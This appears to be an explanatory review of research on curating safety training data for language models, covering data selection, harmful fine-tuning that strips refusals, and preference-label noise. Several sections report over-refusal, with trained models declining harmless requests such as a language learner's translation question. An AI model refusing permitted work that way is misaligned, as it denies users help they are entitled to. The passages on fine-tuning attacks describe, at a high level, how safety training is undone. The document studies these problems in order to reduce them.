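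In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used five methods to select 1,200 harmful requests each from another TRIDENT set, then trained the same model on each selection. Random selection left an average of 13.1% unsafe answers over six tests, and their method, which selects requests to cover more safety features, left 8.9%. Training steps were also equal, so the choice of requests did make a difference. It is less clear that covering more features was the reason, because deliberately covering as few as possible left 13.2%, almost the same as random selection. They also chose training settings that showed differences between datasets clearly, so the gap could be smaller under other settings.

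The features came from a Llama model, but the dataset had the best balance of safety and over-refusal on Qwen3.5 as well. Some of what makes an example useful therefore carries over between models, so a developer may not need to score the data again for each model.

The small dataset reduced general capability almost as much as the larger one. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Less Is Safer lowered its scores on MMLU (an earlier, easier version of MMLU-Pro) and two mathematics tests by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Training it on TRIDENT-Edge, which is eight times as large, lowered them by 1.9 to 2.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, scores changed by less than a point with either dataset.

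### Safety data that lasts through later fine-tuning

All these tests except those in *DataRx* measure a model right after its safety training. Many companies then let customers fine-tune the model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can make it stop refusing harmful requests. An example that teaches a model to refuse well might do little to keep it refusing after this fine-tuning.

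*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) selects safety data for this purpose by simulating the damage. It gives every example a weight and trains the model for one step on the weighted data. It then takes a small training step towards harmful answers and measures how badly the model now predicts 200 safe answers. It raises the weights of examples that keep this error low and, after many rounds, selects the examples with the highest weights.

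They kept 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples, aligned Llama 2 7B on them, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems with 0% to 30% harmful examples mixed in. The attack success rate averaged 61.6%, compared with 65.1% for a random 5,000 and 62.1% for the full set. Mathematics accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 12.4% for the random set and 11.6% for the full set. Selection avoided the safety loss from discarding more than half of the data at random, but it was barely safer than keeping everything. Across three models, with 10% harmful examples, the full set was one point safer than the selected set, and the random set gave the best mathematics scores.

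The main practical gain was faster safety training, which took 1.3 hours instead of 3.0. Selecting the data took 3.9 hours, so the method saves time overall only if developers reuse the selected data for several models.

Changing the alignment dataset had a far larger effect than selecting examples within one. After fine-tuning on mathematics with no harmful examples, the model aligned on all of BeaverTails answered 57.5% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 2.3% for the model aligned on RepNoise-Refusal, a set of about 5,000 refusals. But the RepNoise-Refusal model's rate rose to 54.0% when 30% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and Liu and colleagues reduced it only to 53.4% by selecting the best half of the refusals.

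## Short formulaic refusals and the loss of reasoning ability

Training on plain refusals can make a model much safer, but it may also change how the model handles everything else. Huang and colleagues measured this side effect in reasoning models by training one copy of a model on 1,000 refusals with almost no reasoning and another on 1,000 refusals with full reasoning.

### The two training sets

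The short set, DirectRefusal, consists of harmful questions and refusals from an existing dataset, with the same one-sentence thought added before every refusal.

| Request | Thought | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The home address of the actor Bill Murray | I should not answer this question! | Declines because the address is private |
| The best way to sell weed online | I should not answer this question! | Declines and recommends legal products |
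| "Say something bad" | I should not answer this question! | Declines and offers other help |

The other 1,000 examples came from SafeChain, the 40,000-example dataset that produced less safe models than STAR-1. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SafeChain from 50,000 WildJailbreak requests. They had R1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, write five answers to each request. They kept a request only if Llama Guard rated all five safe, and then picked one of the five at random. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The model reasons for several paragraphs about the user's possible motives, the law and the harm a leak could do, then politely refuses.

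*ThinkSafe* points out that SafeChain's filter, which keeps a request only if all five of R1-70B's answers are safe, favours requests that R1-70B already handles safely. If the model answers a request safely 90% of the time, all five answers will be safe in 59% of cases. If it does so half the time, the figure is 3%, so the hardest requests are the least likely to get into SafeChain.

### Harmfulness and accuracy after training

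The main model was s1.1-32B, which is Qwen's ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with added reasoning training. Huang and colleagues updated all its weights in five passes over each set. They measured harmfulness as the share of harmful answers to 1,000 BeaverTails requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
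| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| Before safety training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| After SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers by 59.6 percentage points and average accuracy by 30.9, leaving the model less accurate than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain cut harmful answers by 29.6 points according to the paper's table (29.1 in its text) and accuracy by 7.1. After DirectRefusal, the model solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, a loss far too large to be noise. After SafeChain, it solved 21 fewer MATH-500 problems, 14 fewer GPQA questions and three fewer AIME problems. Chance could explain much of any one of these three losses, but it is less likely to explain all of them.

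These results suggest that better data does not always improve both safety and reasoning. In the STAR-1 experiments, examples with higher scores made models safer without clearly weakening their reasoning. Most judges of quality would prefer SafeChain's examples to DirectRefusal's, and SafeChain's did preserve far more accuracy. But a developer who discarded DirectRefusal as formulaic and used SafeChain instead would have had a model that gave harmful answers to 31% of harmful requests instead of 1%.

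The safety figure for DirectRefusal may be slightly inflated because its training requests and the test requests both come from BeaverTails. But this overlap isn't the main reason the figure is high. When Xie and colleagues trained the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, the model gave safe answers to at least 98.8% of requests on each of three other test sets.

Indiscriminate refusal is a bigger concern. The same 7-billion-parameter model answered only 49.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 100%. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original model reasons at length and finds the word. The SafeChain model reasons more briefly and wrongly concludes that no such word exists. The DirectRefusal model declines to answer. The judge marks the first two answers as harmful, although a language learner could reasonably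 ask the question.

Refusal may account for some of the lost accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that their trained models kept repeating the stock thought on XSTest, and they suggest that this repetition also explains why the models' MATH-500 answers shared so little wording with the original model's. If so, the models may be refusing some mathematics questions, or answering them without any working, and could still be able to solve them. Neither paper counts such answers.

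The original SafeChain experiments show a similar trade-off. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model without long reasoning, answer SafeChain's 40,000 requests. They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models on the GPT-3.5 answers and, separately, on the SafeChain answers. With the GPT-3.5 answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. With the SafeChain answers, its safety rate rose only to 53.4%, but its coding score stayed at 39.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. This comparison is cleaner than the one with DirectRefusal because both sets of answers respond to the same requests.

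Jiang and colleagues concluded that SafeChain preserves reasoning ability, but Huang and colleagues dispute this. They may disagree because they trained different models. Both of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, as had the model that wrote SafeChain.

### Why unfamiliar answers might weaken reasoning

The proposed mechanism is that training on answers unlike a model's own pulls it away from the way of reasoning it has learned. If the model would probably have written a training answer anyway, its weights need to change little. If the answer is in an unfamiliar style, training has to change the model's style as well as its decision to refuse, and the model uses the same weights for mathematics.

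*ThinkSafe* gives a formula for the size of this mismatch. Let p be the model's own distribution of answers to a harmful request, and α the total probability of its safe ones. Let p₊ be the distribution left after removing the unsafe answers and scaling up the rest to sum to one. For any set of safe training answers with distribution r,

KL(r ‖ p) = log(1/α) + KL(r ‖ p₊),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable cost of giving up unsafe answers. The second is zero only if the training answers are distributed like the model's own safe ones.

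Suppose a model refuses a request 25% of the time, nearly always after some reasoning, and gives one particular stock refusal 0.1% of the time. Training it towards its own refusals gives a divergence of log 4, or about 1.4. Training it towards the stock refusal alone gives log 1,000, or about 6.9, so about 5.5 of that is avoidable. As *ThinkSafe* acknowledges, the formula doesn't show that a larger divergence harms mathematical ability; only experiments can show that.

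Huang and colleagues repeated the training on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. One was DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model, whose outputs should resemble SafeChain's.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 55.6 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
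| LIMO 32B | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

The DeepSeek model lost only two GPQA questions, compared with 14 for s1.1 and 16 for LIMO. This fits the mechanism, but the DeepSeek model also ended up much less safe than s1.1 after the same training. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the trade-off still holds, and perhaps familiar examples change a model less in every respect. However, LIMO lost accuracy and gained no safety, which doesn't fit a trade-off at a fixed rate. The evidence is also only one test on three models, and nobody measured how closely SafeChain resembled each model's writing.

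*ThinkSafe* tested both datasets on seven smaller models and found a broadly similar pattern. SafeChain left average reasoning scores 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than DirectRefusal did on the three DeepSeek models, but 0.4 to 3.1 points lower on three of the four models from the unrelated Qwen3 family. These gaps are small, but they are in the direction the mechanism predicts.

In the same experiments, training on SafeChain made the Qwen3 models less safe, even though Llama Guard had passed every answer in the dataset. The share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 41.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 4.5% to 39.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Jiang and colleagues had found that R1-70B, which wrote the training answers, gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of these requests. The Qwen3 models may have picked up R1-70B's general permissiveness along with its style.

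In a more direct test, two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, were each trained on safety data the other had written using the same method. Qwen3's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, to about 42. Imitating a weaker reasoner could explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the DeepSeek model itself had scored about 54.

Models lost almost no reasoning ability when they were trained on data they wrote themselves. The researchers told each model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and refusal, and then trained it on the filtered results without that instruction. None of the seven models' average reasoning scores fell by more than a point. Qwen3-4B's harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its reasoning score rose from 74.5 to 77.2. When the researchers left out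 the instruction and kept only requests that the model already answered safely five times out of five, training didn't make Qwen3-8B any safer.

Removing the reasoning from these self-written refusals tests the effect of short refusals more directly. Trained on the shortened refusals, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.1 on reasoning instead of 67.6, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 42.0 instead of 44.0. Removing the reasoning therefore seems to lower scores somewhat even when the model wrote the refusals itself, though far less than DirectRefusal lowered those of s1.1.

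The training method probably explains much of that difference. In *ThinkSafe*, DirectRefusal never lowered a model's score by more than 4.7 points. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction BA, so that the model uses W + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 1, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that r = 1 was enough for the best balance, with safety comparable to full training and reasoning close to the original model's. A developer with a formulaic dataset might therefore avoid most of the loss in reasoning ability without changing the data.

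### Rewriting examples instead of discarding them

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, a developer can also keep the examples and reword them. Xie and colleagues asked the model they were about to train to restate each thought and answer in its own words. When a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original text, so they never discarded an example. For the question about selling weed, the model changed the stock thought to "For safety, I must not answer this question." The new answer still refused but suggested selling e-books or courses.

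They did this for three datasets and trained s1.1-7B on both versions of each. The third, R1-ACT, has 959 examples, most of which use fixed phrases to declare the request harmful and end the reasoning. The reasoning scores below are averages over four tests, and the safety scores are average safety rates over three.

| Training data | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
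|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

The model scored 57.8 on reasoning before any safety training, so rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters of the loss. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2% with the original examples, but only to 65.6% with the rewritten ones. A 32-billion-parameter model also recovered most of its loss. It scored 68.4 before training, 47.0 with the original examples and 60.1 with the rewritten ones.

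Rewriting made the refusals slightly less effective, mainly against jailbreaks. With DirectRefusal, the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 1.2% to 8.8% in the smaller model and from 8.4% to 18.0% in the larger one. Xie and colleagues give no XSTest scores for the rewritten sets, so it isn't clear whether rewriting also reduced over-refusal.

They attribute the recovery to a closer match with the model's own distribution. But rewriting also breaks up the repetition, which may matter more. In the table, the two datasets with fixed phrases gained 30.2 and 21.2 points in reasoning, while STAR-1, whose reasoning varies from example to example, gained only 3.4. The rewritten thought about selling weed is still a single sentence, so longer reasoning can't have helped there.

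Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600 from DirectRefusal. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. The requests and the size of the set stayed the same, so this is good evidence that wording matters. In another experiment with only original examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. The setting with 600 original examples thus seems to have given 29.0% in one experiment and 16.4% in the other, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

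Their evidence that the mismatch itself causes the loss is weaker. They compared each trained model's MATH-500 answers with the original model's and found that accuracy was lower when the answers were less similar. But a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different solution, so the lower similarity is partly a result of the lost ability, not its cause. *ThinkSafe* uses a better measure, the perplexity of the training data before training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token. A value of 5 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 7.35 on STAR-1's answers and 1.55 on the model's own.

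### Keeping the reasons and deleting the refusal

A smaller edit can deal with over-refusal. Most refusals contain a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* took 256 safety examples and used a language model to write three versions of each answer: one with only the statement, one with only the reason, and one with both. It mixed each version with 1,024 general examples and trained four base models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on each mixture. It repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

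| Safety examples | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 70 | 35 |

Adding more stock statements made the model refuse more harmless requests, while adding more reasons had almost no effect. Models trained only on reasons also did best in the other three model families, and they were about as safe as the rest. With 256 examples, the Llama model trained only on reasons complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful set and 6% in another, compared with 2% in both for the version trained on statements and reasons. The judge for harmless prompts counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, so the low compliance figures for those prompts partly reflect apologetic answers that still helped.

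Several variations suggest that a repeated opening is the main cause. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different refusal statements raised it to 55%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason lowered the share from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Length doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained on only the first sentence of each reason answered 74% of the harmless prompts.

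The models also linked the statement to particular words. In one version, the researchers added it only to refusals of requests containing the word "shoot", about 51 of the 256. The model then answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, such as those about photography, down from 88%. The share stayed the same or nearly the same for "kill", "drug" and "steal", but it also fell for "money". With reasons that named the requested act, the model answered 80% of harmless prompts, compared with 66% with general reasons.

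These differences in training had no consistent effect on general capability. Average scores over six tests differed by at most 2.3 points between the three versions of the same model. The gaps were larger on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Qwen2.5 scored lower after training on reasons than after training on statements (69.2% against 81.9%), while Gemma 2 scored higher (65.0% against 58.2%).

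Stock refusals therefore don't always cause the large losses that Huang and colleagues found. The models in *Refuse without Refusal* had no long reasoning style to lose, general examples made up 80% of the data in the smallest mix, and the researchers trained with a form of LoRA. DirectRefusal had none of these protections. It contained only refusals, and Huang and colleagues used it to update every weight of a reasoning model.

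## Removing preference pairs with wrong safety labels

A preference pair with the wrong label can teach a model to comply with harmful requests, whereas even a badly worded refusal teaches it to refuse. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* checked the labels in two widely used public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and discarded 88% of the pairs. However, few of the discarded pairs had reversed labels, and the paper doesn't test whether the filtering made models safer.

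### What the labels mean

Anthropic released the HH-RLHF dataset with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). As *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains, Anthropic collected the data in two separate parts. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful one. Together, the two parts hold about 169,000 pairs.

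For PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, Ji and colleagues used language models to write most of the requests and all of the answers. They recorded which of two answers was safer and also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. These two kinds of label can lead to different training sets. *DOG-DPO* (2026) uses the safer answer as the chosen one, while *Suan* (2026) builds its pairs from the separate safe and unsafe labels.

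The safer of two answers can still be harmful. If a user asks how to read a flatmate's messages, "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked" is safer than advice to install hidden spyware, but it still helps the user invade her privacy.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each answer was safe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. It rated 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. They kept only the pairs in which it rated the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. This left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, which they named PiKacHHU.

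| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe (reversed) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF fit the paper's description of the safety labels as "effectively inverted". In most of the others, both answers were harmful. Across the two datasets, roughly 1,000 pairs, or about 1% of the total, were strictly reversed.

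The paper's explanation for HH-RLHF is that "rejected" means less helpful, not less safe, but this is true of only one of the dataset's two parts. Pairs in which both answers are safe can still be harmful to train on. In the paper's example, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. A judge could reasonably rate both as safe, since neither gives the address, but training on the pair would discourage refusal.

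The counts also depend on the judge. Ji and colleagues labelled about half of the answers in their dataset unsafe, while GPT-4o-mini rated about 90% of the answers in its sample unsafe. The sample may have been more harmful than the rest of the dataset, or GPT-4o-mini may have been stricter. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter policy to PKU-SafeRLHF, its verdicts differed from the labels mainly on answers that gave risky facts in a neutral tone. Those are disagreements about policy, so a filter that looks for careless annotators can't resolve them.

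GPT-4o-mini also sometimes labeled harmful answers as safe. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts on their models' answers. They agreed with 93% overall, but considered 13 of the 100 answers it had called safe to be unsafe. If it made this mistake as often when cleaning the data, about one in eight of the remaining chosen answers would still be harmful.

### What a reversed label does to the update

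For a request x with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, the direct preference optimisation loss is

−log σ(βm), where m = log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)].

As before, π is the model now, π₀ is the model before this stage, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far training moves the model from π₀. One training step changes the weights in proportion to

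β σ(−βm) [∇ log π(c|x) − ∇ log π(r|x)],

where ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise a quantity fastest. The part before the bracket sets the size of the step, and the bracket sets its direction. Swapping c and r reverses the direction.

A hypothetical model has only three possible answers to the request about the flatmate's messages. It refuses 60% of the time, suggests waiting for an unlocked phone 20% of the time and recommends spyware 20% of the time. Each answer has a score s, and its probability is proportional to eˢ. At the start m = 0, so σ(−βm) is 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10 (unrealistically large, to make the effect visible), one step adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the chosen answer's score and subtracts 0.5 from the rejected answer's score.

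| Training pair | Refusal | Unlocked phone | Spyware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Refusal chosen, phone rejected | 75.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Phone chosen, refusal rejected (reversed) | 40.7% | 36.9% | 22.4% |
| Phone chosen, spyware rejected (both unsafe) | 57.1% | 31.4% | 11.5% |

The reversed label lowers the chance of a refusal by about 19 percentage points. The pair of unsafe answers hardly changes that chance, and mostly moves probability from the worse answer to the milder one. In a real model all answers depend on the same weights, so raising the probability of one harmful answer might also make the model more likely to comply with other requests.

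Reversed labels have more influence late in training. Once the model has learned from correct pairs until βm = 2, another correct pair has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. Reversing that pair's label changes the sign of m and raises the weight to σ(2), or 0.88, so the wrong label pulls about seven times as hard. A few errors need not undo the training, though. If a share ε of otherwise identical pairs is reversed, the two pulls balance where σ(βm) = 1 − ε. With 2% reversed, they balance at βm = 3.9, where the model still strongly favours the right answer. Errors are more dangerous when they cluster in one subject, because there may be few correct pairs there to outweigh them.

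A developer can swap the labels of reversed pairs instead of discarding them, as Kim, Kim and colleagues do in *SafeDPO*. They report nearly 100% safety but acknowledge that the model becomes more conservative. Swapping doesn't help with the much larger group of pairs in which both answers are harmful.

Pairs whose preferred option is unsafe may still be useful for training. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), discarding all of them, including those where both options were unsafe, made the training method fail to learn safe behaviour. The pairs in that experiment were recorded sequences of actions rather than chat answers, and the training method was different, so the result may not carry over to chat models.

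Developers can also avoid the problem by generating their own pairs. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia paired safe answers to harmful requests with unsafe ones, and helpful answers to harmless requests with needless refusals. A filter that keeps only pairs with an unsafe rejected answer would discard all of the second kind, which teach the model not to over-refuse.

### Training on the cleaned pairs

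*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used the cleaned data for every training method it compared, so it doesn't measure the effect of cleaning. Its main experiment tests the order of the examples. The model answers each request, and a sentence-comparison model measures how much closer its answer is to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. The larger this difference, the easier the pair is considered. Training then goes from easy to hard in three stages, with the current model replacing π₀ after each stage. The researchers compared this with standard DPO, which takes the pairs in random order, on three models whose built-in refusals had been removed. Each cell below gives the percentage for standard DPO, then for staged training. The percentages of harmful answers are averages over three sets of requests, and HellaSwag is a test of common sense.

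| Model | Harmful answers | MMLU | HellaSwag | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2 / 13.9 | 59.9 / 57.9 | 59.7 / 56.5 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.1 / 13.3 | 71.0 / 70.1 | 79.1 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10.3 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 59.9 | 70.1 / 70.3 | 1.6 / 1.1 |

Before training, the three models gave harmful answers to between 74% and 92% of the requests, so even standard DPO on about 7,400 cleaned pairs made them much safer. They also refused almost no harmless XSTest prompts, perhaps because they had so rarely refused before training. Staged training lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard DPO. The capability table doesn't include the models before training, so it doesn't show how much capability either method removed.

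The researchers also report that staged training with 75% of the pairs was at least as safe as standard DPO with all of them. Harmful answers averaged 10.3% instead of 23.6% for Llama and 16.1% instead of 32.9% for Qwen, with one run per setting. But this comparison changes both the training method and the amount of data. Within staged training, going from all the pairs to 75% made no clear difference for Llama (11.4% to 10.3%), but it raised Qwen's harmful answers from 4.0% to 16.1%. At 50%, Qwen reached 46.0%, worse than standard DPO with all the pairs. The researchers removed these pairs at random, so the results show only that discarding good pairs can make a model less safe.

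A second dataset in the paper gives some indirect evidence about data quality. The researchers built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails by matching every answer that annotators had labelled safe with every unsafe answer to the same request, up to 50 pairs per request. After standard DPO on this set, Llama still gave harmful answers to 72.2% of requests and Qwen to 58.5%, much worse than after training on the smaller PiKacHHU. The BeaverTails models also learned their own data poorly, giving the chosen answer the higher probability on only 61% to 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 86% to 89% for models trained on PiKacHHU.

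The researchers suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. That is plausible, but the set also has only 4,617 different requests, each appearing in nearly ten pairs on average, and this low variety could explain part of the gap.

A filter this strict can also leave some subjects with few examples. Requests about malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of PiKacHHU but 11.8% of the test requests. After standard DPO, the three models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test requests on subjects that made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% on the other subjects. The paper doesn't report how common each subject was before cleaning, so the original datasets may already have had these gaps.

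### Removing 10% to 40% of the pairs

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared cleaned data with the original, testing 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and two general preference datasets. Some methods used GPT-4o as a judge, some used reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer), and some used simple measures such as the complexity of the request. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers and then ran DPO on the pairs.

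Yeh and Li's scores measure general preference, not harmlessness. One is the average grade from a separate reward model. The other is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test requests on which GPT-4o rated the model trained on cleaned data at least as highly as the one trained on uncleaned data. GPT-4o was told to give a single grade covering helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail, so a model could score higher by writing more detailed answers without becoming safer. The paper reports no safety rate, over-refusal scores or capability scores.

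The best method removed a pair when more than half of six reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. It raised the average reward from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF and from 6.3 to 8.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. In further tests with eight training algorithms and four additional base models, the reward rose in all 12 settings on HH-RLHF and in 11 of 12 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the gain may come from using reward models both to clean the data and to grade the results, since different reward models can share the same biases.

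Swapping the labels was usually worse than removing the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, swapping the labels that the committee rejected cut the reward to 3.2. Yeh and Li point out that a swap can't fix a pair in which both answers are harmful, and most pairs in this dataset are of that kind, according to GPT-4o-mini.

When the researchers removed a pair only if all six reward models preferred the rejected answer, the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF halved to 3.3. The majority rule raised it by a third. These results are hard to reconcile, because the unanimous rule removes a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes, and that subset should be the most clearly mislabelled. Large variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation than the choice of pairs removed.

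Yeh and Li tested two methods, removing from 10% to 40% of the pairs with each to find the best amount. The reward-gap method subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's and removes the pairs with the lowest result, which can be negative. The difficulty-gap method measures how much the request helps a model predict each answer, and removes the pairs with the smallest difference between chosen and rejected. Each cell gives the average reward, with the win-tie rate in brackets.

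| Data and method | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward gap | 6.00 | 6.14 (57.0%) | 5.93 (66.5%) | 6.33 (68.0%) | 6.06 (66.0%) |
| HH-RLHF, difficulty gap | 6.00 | 6.06 (62.0%) | 5.78 (66.0%) | 5.82 (73.0%) | 5.80 (66.0%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward gap | 6.32 | 6.00 (65.0%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 5.88 (67.0%) | 5.87 (70.5%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, difficulty gap | 6.32 | 7.11 (77.0%) | 6.32 (68.5%) | 6.93 (68.0%) | 6.72 (75.0%) |

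Yeh and Li conclude that the best removal rate is 20% to 30%, and note that this matches earlier estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF. The evidence for a peak there is weak. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the best win-tie rates came at 40% for one method and 10% for the other. Across all four datasets, two methods and two scores, the best result fell at 20% or 30% in 8 of 16 cases, which is the number expected by chance if the four removal rates tested were equally good.

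The win-tie rates also exaggerate the improvement because they count ties in the new model's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50%. On one of the general datasets, the reward-gap method had a win-tie rate of 68% at a setting where the average reward fell. With 200 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, enough to explain many of the differences between neighbouring removal rates.

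Removing too many pairs could still hurt because it discards correct ones. If 25 of every 100 pairs have the wrong label, even a perfect filter that removes 40 will discard 15 of the 75 correct pairs. A real filter makes mistakes, so it starts discarding correct pairs earlier. Training also made a single pass through the data, so removing 40% of the pairs meant 40% fewer updates. Yeh and Li didn't test either explanation.

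### Discarding pairs that damage capability

A correctly labelled pair can still make a model worse at mathematics or coding. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents BALIGN, a method for predicting which pairs do this. It gives every pair a risk score and keeps the 5% with the lowest scores.

The score combines three features. The first is the reference margin, which compares how probable the original model finds the two answers, averaged over their tokens:

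(1/|c|) log π₀(c|x) − (1/|r|) log π₀(r|x),

where |c| and |r| are the lengths in tokens. A large positive margin means that the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn. A large negative one means that training has to overturn a strong preference. BALIGN treats both as risky. The second feature is the difference in length between the two answers, since a large difference can produce a large update that has more to do with length than with quality. The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with general tests such as mathematics and coding problems. BALIGN scales each feature's risk to between 0 and 1 and adds them, with a double weight on vocabulary for one of the two models.

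Kim and colleagues checked the features by splitting HH-RLHF into fifths by each one and training Llama 3.1 8B on each fifth. When they split by reference margin, general capability fell by 0.08 points with the least risky fifth and by 3.48 with the riskiest. When they split by length difference, it fell by 0.38 and 2.19 points, respectively. Shared vocabulary had no clear effect on capability, but the model learned the least about the preferences from the fifth with the most shared vocabulary.

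They then trained two models separately on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. The table gives the results for the harmless part, where 5% is about 2,100 pairs. Capability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, science, coding and mathematics. Alignment is the percentage of held-out HH-RLHF pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Selective DPO is an earlier method that keeps the pairs a model learns most easily.

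| Training pairs | Capability, Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment, Llama 3.1 8B | Capability, Qwen2.5 7B | Alignment, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25 | 81.52 | 44.11 |
| All | 71.44 | 53.92 | 80.03 | 52.17 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 | 80.82 | 47.57 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 71.45 | 55.78 | 78.10 | 53.02 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 | 81.39 | 52.48 |

BALIGN preserved capability better than all 11 alternatives on both models and both parts of the dataset. It also had the best alignment score for Llama on the harmless part, and came second or tied for second in the other three cases. Its alignment scores were slightly higher than those from the full dataset in all four cases.

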